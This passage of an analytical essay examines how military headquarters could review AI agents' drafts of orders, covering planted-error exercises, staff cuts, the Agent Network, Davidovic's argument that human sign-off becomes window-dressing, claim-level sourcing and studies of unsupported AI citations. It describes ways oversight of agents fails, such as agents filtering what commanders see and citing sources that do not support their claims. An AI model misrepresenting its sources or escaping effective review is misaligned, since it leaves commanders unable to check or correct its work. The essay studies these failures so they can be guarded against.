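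The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded the report, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose Donovan system organized the source material. These ties don't make the proposals wrong. The scores provide little evidence of how well the few officers in such a staff could check its plans.

### Counting what reviewers miss

None of these trials planted errors in AI-made products, so nobody knows what share of errors the officers caught. The only published time for a check is that of the Leavenworth huddles, which may not include all the reading. No trial tested whether the same officers caught a smaller share of errors when they had more to review. Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in more military experiments with such tools, writes in *Agentic Warfare* that these experiments are "weakly instrumented" and yield "too little comparative evidence".

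A staff college could run an exercise of a few hours to measure the share of errors officers detect, the time they spend per annex, and how both change as the number of annexes grows. Instructors would carefully check annexes written by an agent against their sources and correct every mistake. They would then plant errors of the kinds the brigade found, such as a reversed phase line or a movement time 45 minutes too short, and delete a few required tasks. The annexes would contain one error on average, but some would have none and others two. Each of 48 officers would spend one hour reviewing two annexes, another reviewing four and a third reviewing eight, in an order that varied between officers. Software would record the time spent on each annex and each source, and the officers would write down every error they found with the correct value.

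If two annexes are just enough to fill the hour, officers given eight should catch a quarter of the share of the errors they caught with two. A higher share would mean they had chosen well what to check, and a lower one would mean the larger pile had made them careless even with the annexes they did check. With 48 officers and two errors each, the smallest pile would give 96 chances to catch an error, enough to measure a detection rate near 50 percent to within about ten points.

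Half of each officer's annexes could come from outside their specialty, which would directly test the worry about the Marine students. If officers caught far fewer errors in those annexes, that would show that a headquarters shouldn't assign an annex to whoever is free.

Officers who know that a test contains errors will look harder than they would on an ordinary night, and one error per annex may be more than a good agent would make. The college could reduce both problems by planting fewer errors in routine coursework over a term, with the students' general consent. It would need many more annexes to get a reliable rate, and it would have to correct each planted error before anyone planned from the annex.

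The exercise should include interruptions, because tired artillery teams busy with radio traffic neglected tasks that nobody was asking them to do. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a large exercise in which instructors at Leavenworth used a language model to play the higher headquarters. A model in that role could send reviewers questions and changes to the division's order while they work, including some changes that make a correct annex wrong.

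## Proposals for smaller headquarters and who would be left to review

Several military writers want to shrink headquarters, though no one has yet run such a test. They expect agents to take over much of the work of staff sections, and the Pentagon has begun to field a system that does some of that work.

### What the Agent Network does

The Department of War's June 25, 2026 announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds." The department's digital and AI office leads the project with the US Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The network builds on the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor and intelligence feeds on one screen where users identify targets, weigh responses and track the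 results, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

The department promises that commanders will make every decision, and the agents don't select or strike targets by themselves. MeriTalk reports that the agents will also support operational planning, so the network covers staff work as well as targeting. An option that involves moving forces is in effect a course of action (COA), and the scan behind it serves as a running estimate. The announcement gives no accuracy figures and doesn't specify who, if anyone, checks an option before a commander sees it.

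The department does promise rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight underlying assumptions, all of which agents weaken. For example, testers assume that people will use the same system that was tested, but an agent that remembers past work changes as it goes, so a good result in June may not describe the same agent in October. Richard and colleagues didn't assess whether people can supervise agents, which would take experiments with people, but they warn that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee oversight.

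An intelligence security official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) thought that governing every agent would be nearly impossible. The official doesn't work on the Agent Network and was talking about the agents that people across the department build for themselves. For now, Army Cyber Command avoids the problem by having people check all of its agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

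### Why fewer people and smaller command posts go together

An enemy can find a command post by its radio emissions and vehicles, then hit it with drones or long-range weapons. Richards and Arrington (2026) write in the War on the Rocks essay *The Machine Staff* that Army planners are already redesigning command posts to disperse and move quickly, as Ukrainian forces do. A smaller staff needs less equipment and emits less. Jensen and Strohmeyer add that Chinese doctrine aims to paralyze an opponent's decision networks. They think a headquarters that can't disperse might not survive the opening salvo.

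Until recently, a headquarters could become much smaller only by doing less. The case for cutting staff now depends on AI agents doing the collecting, summarizing and formatting. Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*, argue that larger organizations with more scattered processes used to need more people and more time to make a decision. They expect AI to speed up decisions, but leave to others the question of how far officers should trust the tools.

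Dispersing a headquarters makes AI agents more useful but harder to rely on. Officers spread over several vehicles can't walk across a tent to ask a question, so they would depend on software to keep their estimates consistent. That software needs a network, and if the enemy jams it, each vehicle has only the last estimates it received. Moving a command post every day also takes hours that its officers could have spent reading.

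Earlier technology didn't reliably make staff work simpler. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) describes military organizations that, over half a century, became more dependent on information systems and had more trouble with coordination. The systems may not have caused the trouble, since operations also grew more complicated. Richards and Arrington describe how adding specialties can make coordination harder. Each new specialty in a headquarters, such as cyber or space, has to reconcile its work with all the others. Six sections form 15 pairs, and twelve form 66. If a headquarters halves its staff but keeps twelve sections, half as many people have to reconcile the same 66 pairs. This supports Richards and Arrington's objection to giving every section an AI assistant without changing the organization chart.

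### Half the staff and twice the output

Halving the number of reviewers halves the time available for each claim, and also doubling the number of claims cuts it to a quarter. The table starts from the earlier example of an order with 400 claims and six reviewers who each have an hour. It again assumes that each check takes two minutes, that one claim in a hundred is wrong, and that reviewers catch every error in the claims they check.

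| Headquarters | Reviewers | Claims | Time available per claim | Share checked | Errors that go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 400 | 54 seconds | 45% | 2.2 |
| Output doubles | 6 | 800 | 27 seconds | 22.5% | 6.2 |
| Staff halves | 3 | 400 | 27 seconds | 22.5% | 3.1 |
| Both | 3 | 800 | 13.5 seconds | 11.25% | 7.1 |

In 13.5 seconds a reviewer can read a claim but can't open its source. The smaller headquarters sends out more than three times as many errors as before. To get back to 2.2 errors, it would need an agent that makes one error in about 320 claims instead of one in 100. That is possible, but a commander would have to know the agent's error rate before cutting the staff, and so far the military trials haven't measured it.

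The example also assumes each reviewer still has only an hour. Officers who no longer draft could review for longer, and three reviewers with four hours each would restore the original 54 seconds. A headquarters with a day's notice has only eight hours for all its planning, so the agent's draft would have to be ready by the halfway point. The 101st Airborne's brigade managed that with its defense order. The bottom row of the table applies if the commander uses the saved time to issue the order sooner.

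### Cutting the producers

Richards and Arrington would make the deepest cuts among people who produce information and the lightest among those with the expertise to challenge it. They would start by automating data collection and briefing assembly, which take many staff hours but little judgment. They write that the Army has found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because staffs present raw data instead of analysis. Intelligence synthesis and course-of-action development are harder to automate, and they expect officers doing that work to shift from building the analysis to questioning it. Commanders would still make the decisions about risk.

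Keeping all the reviewers prevents fewer errors than one might expect. In the table, a headquarters that doubles its output and keeps all six reviewers still lets 6.2 errors through, compared with 7.1 with three. Experts make a bigger difference than that if they can tell which claims to doubt, a skill the table leaves out.

The best reply to Richards and Arrington is that people who produce information also check it. The sergeant who compiles the fuel table may phone the battalions for their figures and hear that two tankers have broken down. An agent that only reads the table wouldn't learn about the tankers. An enemy can exploit the lack of checking by feeding the system decoy formations and false signals, and Richards and Arrington themselves warn that a headquarters with too few analysts could become very efficient at processing a false picture. They also point out that China's procurement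 documents present AI partly as a way to make up for weak officers, a bet they think the United States shouldn't copy.

A small expert staff is also fragile. A headquarters with six sections that works around the clock needs 12 experienced officers to keep one awake in each section, with no allowance for illness or casualties. Richards and Arrington accept that spare people help a headquarters survive the loss of a section chief. They propose that the Pentagon test a different staff design in one headquarters. The test would be more useful for judging review if it counted the errors that reached subordinate units as well as the hours saved.

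### Training a few officers to audit agents

Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers who can direct AI agents, audit their recommendations and take over when networks fail. They would teach officers data visualization and enough statistics and computer science to understand what the agents produce. They also want audit trails that show how an agent reached a recommendation.

The designs differ in how much human review they include. In the Networked Staff, human experts review what the agents infer, which Jensen and Strohmeyer say could slow the flow of data. In the Relational Staff, each group of agents runs a full planning cycle in seconds, and the commander chooses between whole plans. One group might plan an area defense while another plans an early attack by fire.

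Competing plans could help a reviewer, because a disagreement between two groups shows where to look. But groups built on the same model and fed the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest adjusting each group's temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less varied. That would produce a wider range of plans, but if the data gave the wrong location for a bridge, all the plans would use that location.

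To audit a fuel estimate, an officer has to know what a tank battalion burns in a day of fighting as well as how agents work. Jensen and Strohmeyer partly concede this, saying that the Relational Staff fails if the commander lacks the experience to ask the right questions. Among the Marine students, officers working outside their specialty relied on the tool most, and members of a very small staff would work outside theirs every day.

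Taking over from failed agents is even harder for a small staff. If drafting an order by hand takes 30 hours of work, three officers need ten hours each, but with a day's notice the headquarters has only eight hours to produce the order. A staff this small could keep fighting without its agents only by writing much shorter orders, which it would need to practice beforehand.

### Review against a faster enemy

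An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that a cycle with a human decision in it runs at human speed, however fast the machine is. It describes the review step as both a safeguard and "a structural disadvantage" if an enemy lets software observe, decide and act without waiting for anyone.

The argument is strongest for cyber defense. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. If an attacker needs only minutes to exploit a flaw, a patch that waits for a reviewer will come too late.

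The same piece says that people add value in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics, so it doesn't call for removing reviewers from staff work. Staff work moves at a different pace. A battalion that needs eight and a half hours to walk 17 kilometers gains little from an order that arrives 90 minutes sooner. By the earlier estimate, an officer would take about 95 minutes to check a brigade order for the four kinds of error that the 101st's section chiefs found, or 7 percent of the 23 hours the staff took. The delay matters more for a fragmentary order that tells a unit to move within the hour.

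The Cipher Brief piece also describes a dilemma that applies to any headquarters. If the reviewer redoes the AI's work, the AI saves little, and if not, the reviewer adds little. Many claims avoid this dilemma because they take far less time to check than to produce. An officer can compare a phase line with the overlay in 20 seconds. The dilemma remains for a movement time, since the only good check is to recalculate it.

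Some reviewers can't check the work at all. The piece cites a 2025 ProPublica investigation into Microsoft's "digital escorts," staff in the United States who entered changes to government cloud systems on behalf of engineers in China. The escorts were often less skilled than the engineers and didn't understand the changes they were making. A logistics officer who signs an artillery annex because nobody else is awake is in much the same position. The piece recommends slowing the system or narrowing its task until reviewers can properly check the work, or else admitting that the machine decides and designing the controls to match.

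### Is sign-off window-dressing?

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues against relying on a final signature. She writes about agents that fuse battlefield data for lethal targeting. Such an agent decides which sensors to consult, when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person. It interprets conflicting reports, such as a drone feed that shows four vehicles, a patrol's mention of "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request for a different number of trucks. It also breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones, reorders them as the situation changes, and uses its memory of earlier events to judge new ones.

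In her view, these choices largely determine which target reaches the commander. Her modest standard for human judgment is that it should be part of the explanation of why something happened. A commander who reasons only about what the agent selected doesn't meet that standard. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

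Davidovic answers three objections:

- People exercise judgment when they build and test the agent. She replies that the agent changes its plans and its memory so much afterward that nobody's earlier intent explains the result.
- People can monitor the agent while it works. She replies that it makes too many decisions for anyone to follow, so the monitor would have to be another AI.
- A person still makes the final decision. She answers this with the prosecutor, and concludes that sign-off in such cases is "little more than window-dressing."

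She considers a ban unrealistic. Instead she wants better testing, guardrails that don't depend on a language model to interpret them, and limits on how far removed human judgment can be from the outcome.

Her standard also helps to sort staff products, though she doesn't apply it to them. In the 101st's brigade, a battalion stopped at a given line because the plans officer and the commander had decided it should. The AI only wrote the decision down, so reviewing its draft was a real check. The brigade's picture of the enemy is different. If the bot that processed the spot reports had dropped those about one enemy column, the bot would be the reason the plan ignored that column. The Agent Network's options are closer to this case, because the agents choose what to show.

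The strongest reply is that an officer, like the prosecutor, can ask for the file. A brigade could have someone compare 60 randomly chosen spot reports a day with the original sensor data, which would take two hours at two minutes each. After ten days, the 600 reports would be enough to measure an error rate of 5 percent to within about two points. Davidovic's answer is that whoever did this would be judging the agent's performance and not the facts behind a decision. That is true, but commanders have always had to decide how far to trust sources they couldn't examine in full. The sample wouldn't reveal the missing column, though. In a criminal case, a defense lawyer can produce the alibi, but nobody in a headquarters has that job unless the commander assigns it.

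A rival proposal would rely less on reviewing each product and more on qualifying the agent. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, by a writer who runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby, recommends testing agents on real missions, putting them under commanders and having the commanders own the risk. The essay also cites evidence that qualification is difficult. In tests by the nonprofit METR, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Similarly, an agent that plans a river crossing well may get a grid reference wrong, and a reviewer couldn't predict that error from the agent's qualification in planning. An agent with a memory would also need to requalify as it changed.

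### Time, or the willingness to say no

Christopher Denzel, a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, disagrees with the premise of this debate, writing in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (2026) that the scarce thing in a headquarters is now "the willingness to say no" rather than time.

Denzel argues that a campaign has more objectives than its resources can cover, so a commander has to let some of them suffer, and the data can't settle which ones. A language model tends to produce a balanced plan that gives every objective a share. Such a plan looks complete, so a staff can approve it without noticing that nobody has set priorities. Denzel has seen staffs accept a coherent AI recommendation in place of a decision.

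Denzel's evidence comes from his own team, whose planners used several language models to define the roles of US Forces Japan, which combines military readiness, alliance management, policy and diplomacy. Each version the models produced was tidy and defensible, but each failed at a different point, usually by making one role serve another. Because new versions took little effort to produce, the planners could compare the failures. They recommended that the commander accept three separate roles that don't fit into one scheme. Denzel wants staffs to present AI-generated versions and explain where each one fails.

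The best reply to Denzel is that he describes campaign planning, where a staff has time to compare versions. An officer with 13.5 seconds per claim doesn't have time to find a good reason to reject one. Denzel partly agrees, writing that it takes time to find the point where a commander has to judge, and that commanders and staffs should slow down.

The experiments suggest that attention matters more than willingness for catching factual errors, because only one student in the second Berlin experiment accepted the diagnosis after noticing that the readings contradicted it. The Army War College player who still cited the machine's approval after his team had found the flaw in its plan is better evidence for Denzel's view. A headquarters probably needs both time to catch a reversed phase line and willingness to reject a plan that avoids a hard choice. Cutting staff reduces the time, and may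 also reduce the willingness if the one remaining planner has to tell the commander alone that the plan isn't ready.

### Where the next reviewers would learn

The officers who caught the 101st's errors had learned their fields before AI could draft an order. If captains and lieutenants no longer draft, they may not develop the same judgment. War on the Rocks' *Automating the Action Officer* warns that too much automation will erode the workforce's critical thinking, and Richards and Arrington fear that a staff will lose the habit of planning without machines. Denzel suggests how this could happen, writing that slow, laborious planning used to force planners to dwell on complex issues. All three sources argue from experience and offer no measurements.

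Some experimental results bear on the question indirectly. The Berlin students who struggled at night without the more automated aid had come to depend on it within two hours, but they were also tired, and the result may reveal little about skills that officers build over years. A study that Silver and colleagues cite found that AI raised the performance of trained users by 43 percent if they had been below average and by 17 percent if above. The researchers measured these people while they still had the AI, so the figures don't show what they could do alone, but they do suggest that a commander will find it harder to spot good reviewers. Two officers whose work would have scored 50 and 80 without AI would score about 72 and 94 with it, narrowing the gap from 30 points to 22.

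Cutting junior drafters could also leave too few officers to become section chiefs. Suppose a division has eight section chiefs who each serve two years, so it needs four new ones a year. If it also has 24 junior officers who draft for two years each, 12 finish every year and the division can choose the best third. If it cuts the drafters to six, three finish every year, one fewer than it needs. The division could bring in chiefs from elsewhere, but not if every division had made the same cut. The shortage would take years to appear, because a captain who drafts less now may not run a division staff section until the 2030s. This risk of a shortage is the main weakness in the plan to cut producers and keep challengers, because today's challengers mostly started out as producers.

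On the other hand, much of what junior officers produce teaches them little. Copying figures into a briefing slide doesn't make anyone a better judge of a scheme of maneuver. AI can also give officers more practice at the work that does teach them. At Leavenworth, groups with an AI umpire got through more turns of a wargame in an afternoon than groups without one, and in each turn the officers had to face the consequences of their plan.

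A headquarters that wrote one order in five without AI would lose only a fifth of the time the agents save. Junior officers could draft that order and the section chiefs could review it, which would also let the chiefs practice on a draft whose author can answer questions. For the other four orders, the commander could have a captain explain the concept aloud before the agent drafts it, as the 101st's plans officer did, so that the captain still has to work out the plan.

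A staff college could test whether skill is fading by adding a comparison to an exercise with planted errors. Half the officers would come from units that had drafted with agents for a year and half from units that hadn't, and both groups would review the same annexes without AI. Because the groups might differ in other ways, the college would also need to test them before the year began.

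## Marking sources and assumptions claim by claim

A reviewer with 13.5 seconds for each claim can't open its source, partly because finding the right passage often takes longer than reading it. If the draft linked each claim to its source passage, the reviewer could check more claims. US intelligence agencies have long asked their human analysts to do something similar.

### What intelligence analysts have to show

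In October 2002, U.S. intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programs that was badly wrong and stated levels of confidence without explaining them. After that failure and the September 11 attacks, Congress required regular evaluations of intelligence products, including how well they express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, turned this requirement into rules called Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards for written analysis.

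One standard for intelligence analysis requires analysts to distinguish three kinds of statement. The first is the underlying intelligence, such as a drone's sighting of 40 vehicles at a crossroads. The second is an assumption, a supposition that frames or supports an argument, such as that the vehicles are the enemy's only reserve. The third is a judgment, a conclusion drawn from the other two, such as that no other force can counterattack tomorrow. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst has to state the assumption and explain how the judgment would be affected if it were false. Where appropriate, the analyst also lists indicators, which are events that would change the judgment.

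The directive treats uncertainty as two separate things. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, and confidence is how good the basis for the judgment is. A product that gives a confidence level can't put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. An analyst could have high confidence that an attack is unlikely, and a hurried reader might remember only the word "high". For likelihood, analysts choose from fixed terms:

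| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (number 206), calls for a numbered endnote whenever the text names a source or a judgment depends on one. The note gives the source's originator, date, page and an identifier that lets a reader find it. It should point to the most original usable source, so an analyst who read a summary of a patrol report should normally cite the report itself. Analysts also describe how reliable a source is and note when its information is much older than its publication date.

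Directive 203 governs intelligence analysis, and Directive 206 applies only to types of product that the agencies put on a central list. Neither was written for operation orders. Directive 206 tells analysts to avoid exhaustive source listings, so marking every claim in an order would go further than the intelligence agencies do.

Directive 206 makes an exception for urgent work, including unit-level military operations. An analyst can issue the product without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources within 30 days. The reissued version is little use to people reviewing an order that expires the next night, because they need the sources before the commander signs. An agent that recorded its sources as it drafted could reduce the need for the exception.

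A December 2024 ODNI standard extended the sourcing rules to AI-generated reports and generative AI systems, according to MeriTalk. Pangea Research's summary of the standard says analysts have to document details such as the model version, prompt and settings, because the same model can give different answers to different prompts. If a provider passes on someone else's data, the citation should identify who created the data and what the provider changed.

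If a headquarters discovered a fault in one version of an agent, it could use these details to find every draft that version wrote. But a reviewer checking a fuel figure still needs the supply record the agent used.

### Recording and retiring planning assumptions

An order also depends on planning assumptions, which are unproven statements about things nobody can look up yet. A plan treats them as true so that planning can go on. Hammons's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* quotes the 2017 edition of JP 5-0, the joint planning manual, which defines a fact as "a statement of information known to be true" and requires an assumption to be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue.

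Hammons advises planners to keep the list of assumptions short and not to assume the problem away. His example of a bad assumption is "We will establish sea control no later than D+9", meaning nine days after the operation starts. Sea control is a task for the naval force, so the plan has to achieve it, not assume it. An agent asked for a complete plan could easily make this mistake, since a convenient assumption can make a plan with a gap look finished.

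Even facts need a date, because they can change while staff are writing the plan. Joint planners work from quarterly tables of available forces. A detailed plan generally takes 18 to 24 months, so six to eight new tables come out during the writing. Hammons tells planners to write down which table the plan assumes. A brigade's fuel figures have the same problem, but they go out of date in hours.

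Planners are supposed to revisit their list of assumptions as events develop. An assumption that a report confirms becomes a fact, and the staff can take it off the list. If an assumption is false, the staff needs a branch plan, an alternative it has ideally already prepared. Hammons suggests identifying branch plans by asking what would happen if each assumption failed. A staff could keep its assumptions in a register that gives each one an owner, a deadline for confirming it, and the report that would disprove it.

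Hammons also describes a fictional planning group that loses most of a day because its members can't agree on which facts and assumptions matter. He recommends starting from ready-made categories, such as enemy behavior, available forces and allies' willingness to grant access to ports. An agent could propose entries under each heading, and the planners would only have to accept or reject them.

### Annotating an agent's draft

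An agent could annotate its draft in five steps:

1. Split the text into claims. "1st Battalion crosses at 0500 and reaches Amber by 0730" contains at least two, and a source that supports one may not support the other. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "it" becomes "1st Battalion".
2. Label each claim as copied (the source states it), calculated (arithmetic produces it from other figures), inferred (someone concluded it from evidence) or assumed (nothing confirms it yet).
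3. Link each claim to a passage, giving the document, its version and the paragraph. A link to a 100-page order saves the reviewer very little.
4. Record the calculation, with its inputs and formula. If an ordinary program does the arithmetic, the reviewer has only the inputs and the method left to check.
5. Record when the data were true. A fuel figure that the agent read at 0200 may describe the tanks at 1800 the evening before.

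The labels show a reviewer how to check each claim. The reviewer compares a copied claim with its source and checks the inputs to a calculated one. An inferred claim needs review by someone who knows the field, and a person must decide whether the commander can accept an assumed one. The link and the recorded steps together form the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it.

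The agent should link each claim to its source while it writes. If it finishes the text first and then searches for support, it will look for passages that agree with the text, which may not be the ones it used.

Ordinary software can check some of the annotations before a person sees them. It can confirm that a cited passage exists, compare the numbers and names in the claim with those in the passage, redo the arithmetic and flag any claim without a label. It can't determine whether an inference is sound.

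### One paragraph before and after

This invented paragraph uses the earlier attack, in which phase line Amber is 5 kilometers from the start and Cobalt is at 12:

"1st Battalion crosses the start line at 0500, advances to phase line Amber by 0730 and stops. 2nd Battalion passes through and reaches phase line Cobalt by 1100. The bridge on Route Gold will carry supply trucks. The enemy reserve is unlikely to arrive before 1500."

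With annotations, the same paragraph becomes seven claims:

| Claim | Label | Source or calculation | Data as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st Battalion crosses at 0500 | Copied | Division order, paragraph 3 | 1400 |
| 1st Battalion stops at Amber | Copied | Record of the commander's decision | 1600 |
| It reaches Amber by 0730 | Calculated | 5 km at 2 km an hour is 2.5 hours | Overlay of 1400 |
| 2nd Battalion goes on to Cobalt | Copied | Record of the commander's decision | 1600 |
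| It reaches Cobalt by 1100 | Calculated | 7 km at 2 km an hour is 3.5 hours, from 0730 | Overlay of 1400 |
| The bridge will carry supply trucks | Assumed | Scouts report by 0300; if it's down, the detour adds 90 minutes | None |
| The reserve is unlikely to arrive before 1500 | Inferred | Two reports that place it 30 km away | 2200 |

The table shows several weaknesses that are easy to miss in the plain paragraph. The 1100 arrival allows no time for 2nd Battalion to pass through 1st Battalion's positions. Both arrival times assume a speed of 2 kilometers an hour, which doesn't appear in the order. At 1.5 kilometers an hour, 1st Battalion reaches Amber at 0820 and 2nd Battalion reaches Cobalt at 1300, even if passing through takes no time. If the staff uses ODNI's terms, "unlikely" means a 20 to 45 percent chance that the reserve arrives before 1500, though a commander might not have read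 it that way.

The next table shows the estimated time one reviewer needs. The times are illustrative and use the earlier figures of two minutes to compare a claim with its source, six to redo a movement calculation and ten to rework an inference. The last column includes the time spent reading the labels.

| Kind of claim | Number | Plain draft | Annotated draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 3 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
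| Calculated | 2 | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Assumed | 1 | 4 minutes, searching for a report that doesn't exist | 1 minute |
| Inferred | 1 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Total | 7 | 32 minutes | 13 minutes 15 seconds |

The reviewer saves almost 19 minutes on one paragraph. Most claims in an order are simpler than these, but if annotation cut the average check from two minutes to one, the six reviewers with an hour each could check 360 of the order's 400 claims instead of 180. All these savings depend on the links being right.

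### How often the source doesn't support the claim

In medicine, AI systems often cite sources that don't fully support what they write. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu and colleagues put 800 medical questions to seven language models and compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of the answers had at least one statement that its sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. Another AI system did the comparing, but doctors' independent assessments supported its results.

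Specialized products didn't remove the problem. Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools for *Hallucination-Free?*, also published in 2025, and found that the tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Their definition included answers that stated the law correctly but cited a case that didn't support it. A staff document has the same kind of error when it gives a correct phase line but links to the wrong paragraph, which misleads anyone who relies on the link later.

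In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 percent of the answers.

These percentages count different things, so averaging them would be misleading. The systems searched the web or large legal databases, while an agent drafting a brigade order may have only a few dozen documents to cite, which should make its task easier. Newer models may also do better. But military documents are full of near-identical names and grid references, and an agent can easily link to the right kind of sentence about the wrong battalion. A headquarters would have to measure its own agent's rate by checking a sample of links.

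Links that don't support their claims also slow the review. Suppose a reviewer spends one minute on each annotated claim, plus another two minutes finding the right source when the link fails. If 30 percent of the links fail, the average rises to 1.6 minutes per claim, and the six reviewers check 225 claims in the hour. That is 56 percent of the claims in the order, compared with 45 percent without annotation. The advantage disappears when half the links fail. The calculation assumes that reviewers open every link, and experiments suggest that many people don't.

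### Whether marks lead people to check

A citation can persuade people who never check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, a 2025 paper by Ding and colleagues, people asked a chatbot questions and saw answers with zero, one or five citations. They reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations reported less trust.

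Li and Aral found the same that year in a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*. Links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. Highlighting how confident the AI was in its statements made people less willing to trust the results, whether that confidence was high or low, so the highlights worked as a general warning and did little to help people tell good statements from bad.

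Both experiments measured trust, not whether people caught errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, came closer to measuring that. In it, 308 people answered factual questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An officer who reads an agent's fluent justification for a fuel estimate is in the same position as the people who saw only an explanation.

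The choice of which parts to highlight also matters. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 30 programmers work with AI-written code. Highlighting the parts the model had generated with the lowest probability helped no more than leaving the code unmarked. Programmers finished faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights marked the parts a separate model predicted they would change. A headquarters that kept a record of its section chiefs' corrections to earlier drafts could train or instruct a tool to mark similar claims. Marks based on the agent's own uncertainty estimates would be easier to produce but probably less useful.

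The West Point cadets in the aircraft study also reacted to a label. They changed their answers more often when they heard that the AI had been extensively tested. A green tick beside a claim might have the same effect.

The participants in these experiments weren't staff officers with orders to sign, and their tasks were short. Still, the results suggest that a link helps readers who open it and may do harm otherwise. A review screen could therefore leave a claim's status blank until the reviewer types in the value from the source. That would take longer than clicking a box, but the reviewer would have to look at the division's order to type "Amber" from it.

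The planted-error exercise proposed for staff colleges could test this with little extra work. Half of the annexes would have annotations, and some planted errors would come with a link to a passage that contradicts the claim. If officers caught more errors per hour with annotations overall but fewer of the errors that came with a link, the college would know that the links were causing officers to miss some errors.

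### Errors that annotation leaves in place

A claim can match its linked source even when the source is bad. The fuel figure may match a supply record that is itself wrong, as the body counts in Vietnam were. The link may go to the original order when the division changed a boundary two hours ago in a fragmentary order. The source may also be another agent's summary, in which case the reviewer is comparing one draft with another. Following ODNI's preference for the most original source would prevent this last problem. For sources that change, Directive 206 requires the agency to preserve a record for at least a year. A staff would likewise have to save a copy of the running estimate the agent read, because the live version will show different numbers once it is updated.

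Annotations attach to claims, so they can't reveal a task that the draft left out. Software could show the reviewer every sentence of the division's order that no claim in the draft links to. If that order has 300 sentences and the draft's links cover 240 of them, reading the other 60 at ten seconds each takes ten minutes. Most will be irrelevant to the brigade, but a missed task would be among them unless the agent had linked some other claim to its sentence. The method doesn't work for intelligence reports, because almost none of the spot reports that a brigade receives would appear in an order, so the reviewer would have to read nearly all of them.

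A wrong label can do more harm than no label. Suppose a report says that enemy vehicles are moving east, and the draft says the enemy is withdrawing east and labels this claim "copied". The vehicles might be repositioning for an attack. If 300 of an order's 400 claims are labeled "copied" and 3 percent of those are really inferences, nine inferences will get a 45-second check instead of a specialist's ten-minute review. Software that compares each claim's wording with its source can catch some of these errors, including this one, because "withdrawing" doesn't appear in the report.

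A simple word match would miss other errors. If the agent swaps Amber and Cobalt, the match will pass the claim as long as both names appear in the division's sentence about the two lines, which they probably do. Asking the same agent whether the sentence supports the claim is a weak check, because it may misread the sentence the same way twice. A different model might read it correctly, though the AI code reviewers in the earlier benchmark sometimes trusted misleading descriptions of the code. For control measures, a person comparing the text with the map is still the better check.

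Some reviewers won't be allowed to open the source. Under Directive 206, a source note can leave out details that would make it more highly classified than the text, as long as a reader with the right access can still find the source. A logistics officer reviewing the order might see only an identifier for the report that supports a stated enemy position. Someone with access would have to compare the claim with the report and record that they had done so. In a small headquarters, that may be the same intelligence officer who signed off the annex, so no second person would check the claim. An agent on an unclassified network also can't link to a classified overlay, because it has no access to it.

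Finally, annotations add to what reviewers must read. At 15 seconds each, the notes on 400 claims take 100 minutes, more than a quarter of the six reviewers' total of six hours. A screen that shows only the labels and opens the rest on request would reduce this time.

The battalions don't need most of the notes. ODNI has agencies keep the fully sourced version as the document of record even when they circulate a reduced one, and a brigade could do the same. The assumptions should stay in the circulated copy, though, because a battalion commander who knows that nobody has confirmed the bridge can send someone to look at it.

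## Spending review time where an error costs most

Source links shorten each check, but a reviewer with ten minutes still has to choose which claims to check. Someone who starts on page one and reads until time runs out may never reach the timings in an annex. In consequence-weighted triage, reviewers instead start with the claims where an error would do the most harm relative to the time needed to check them.

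### The value of a minute

The ranking needs four estimates for each claim:

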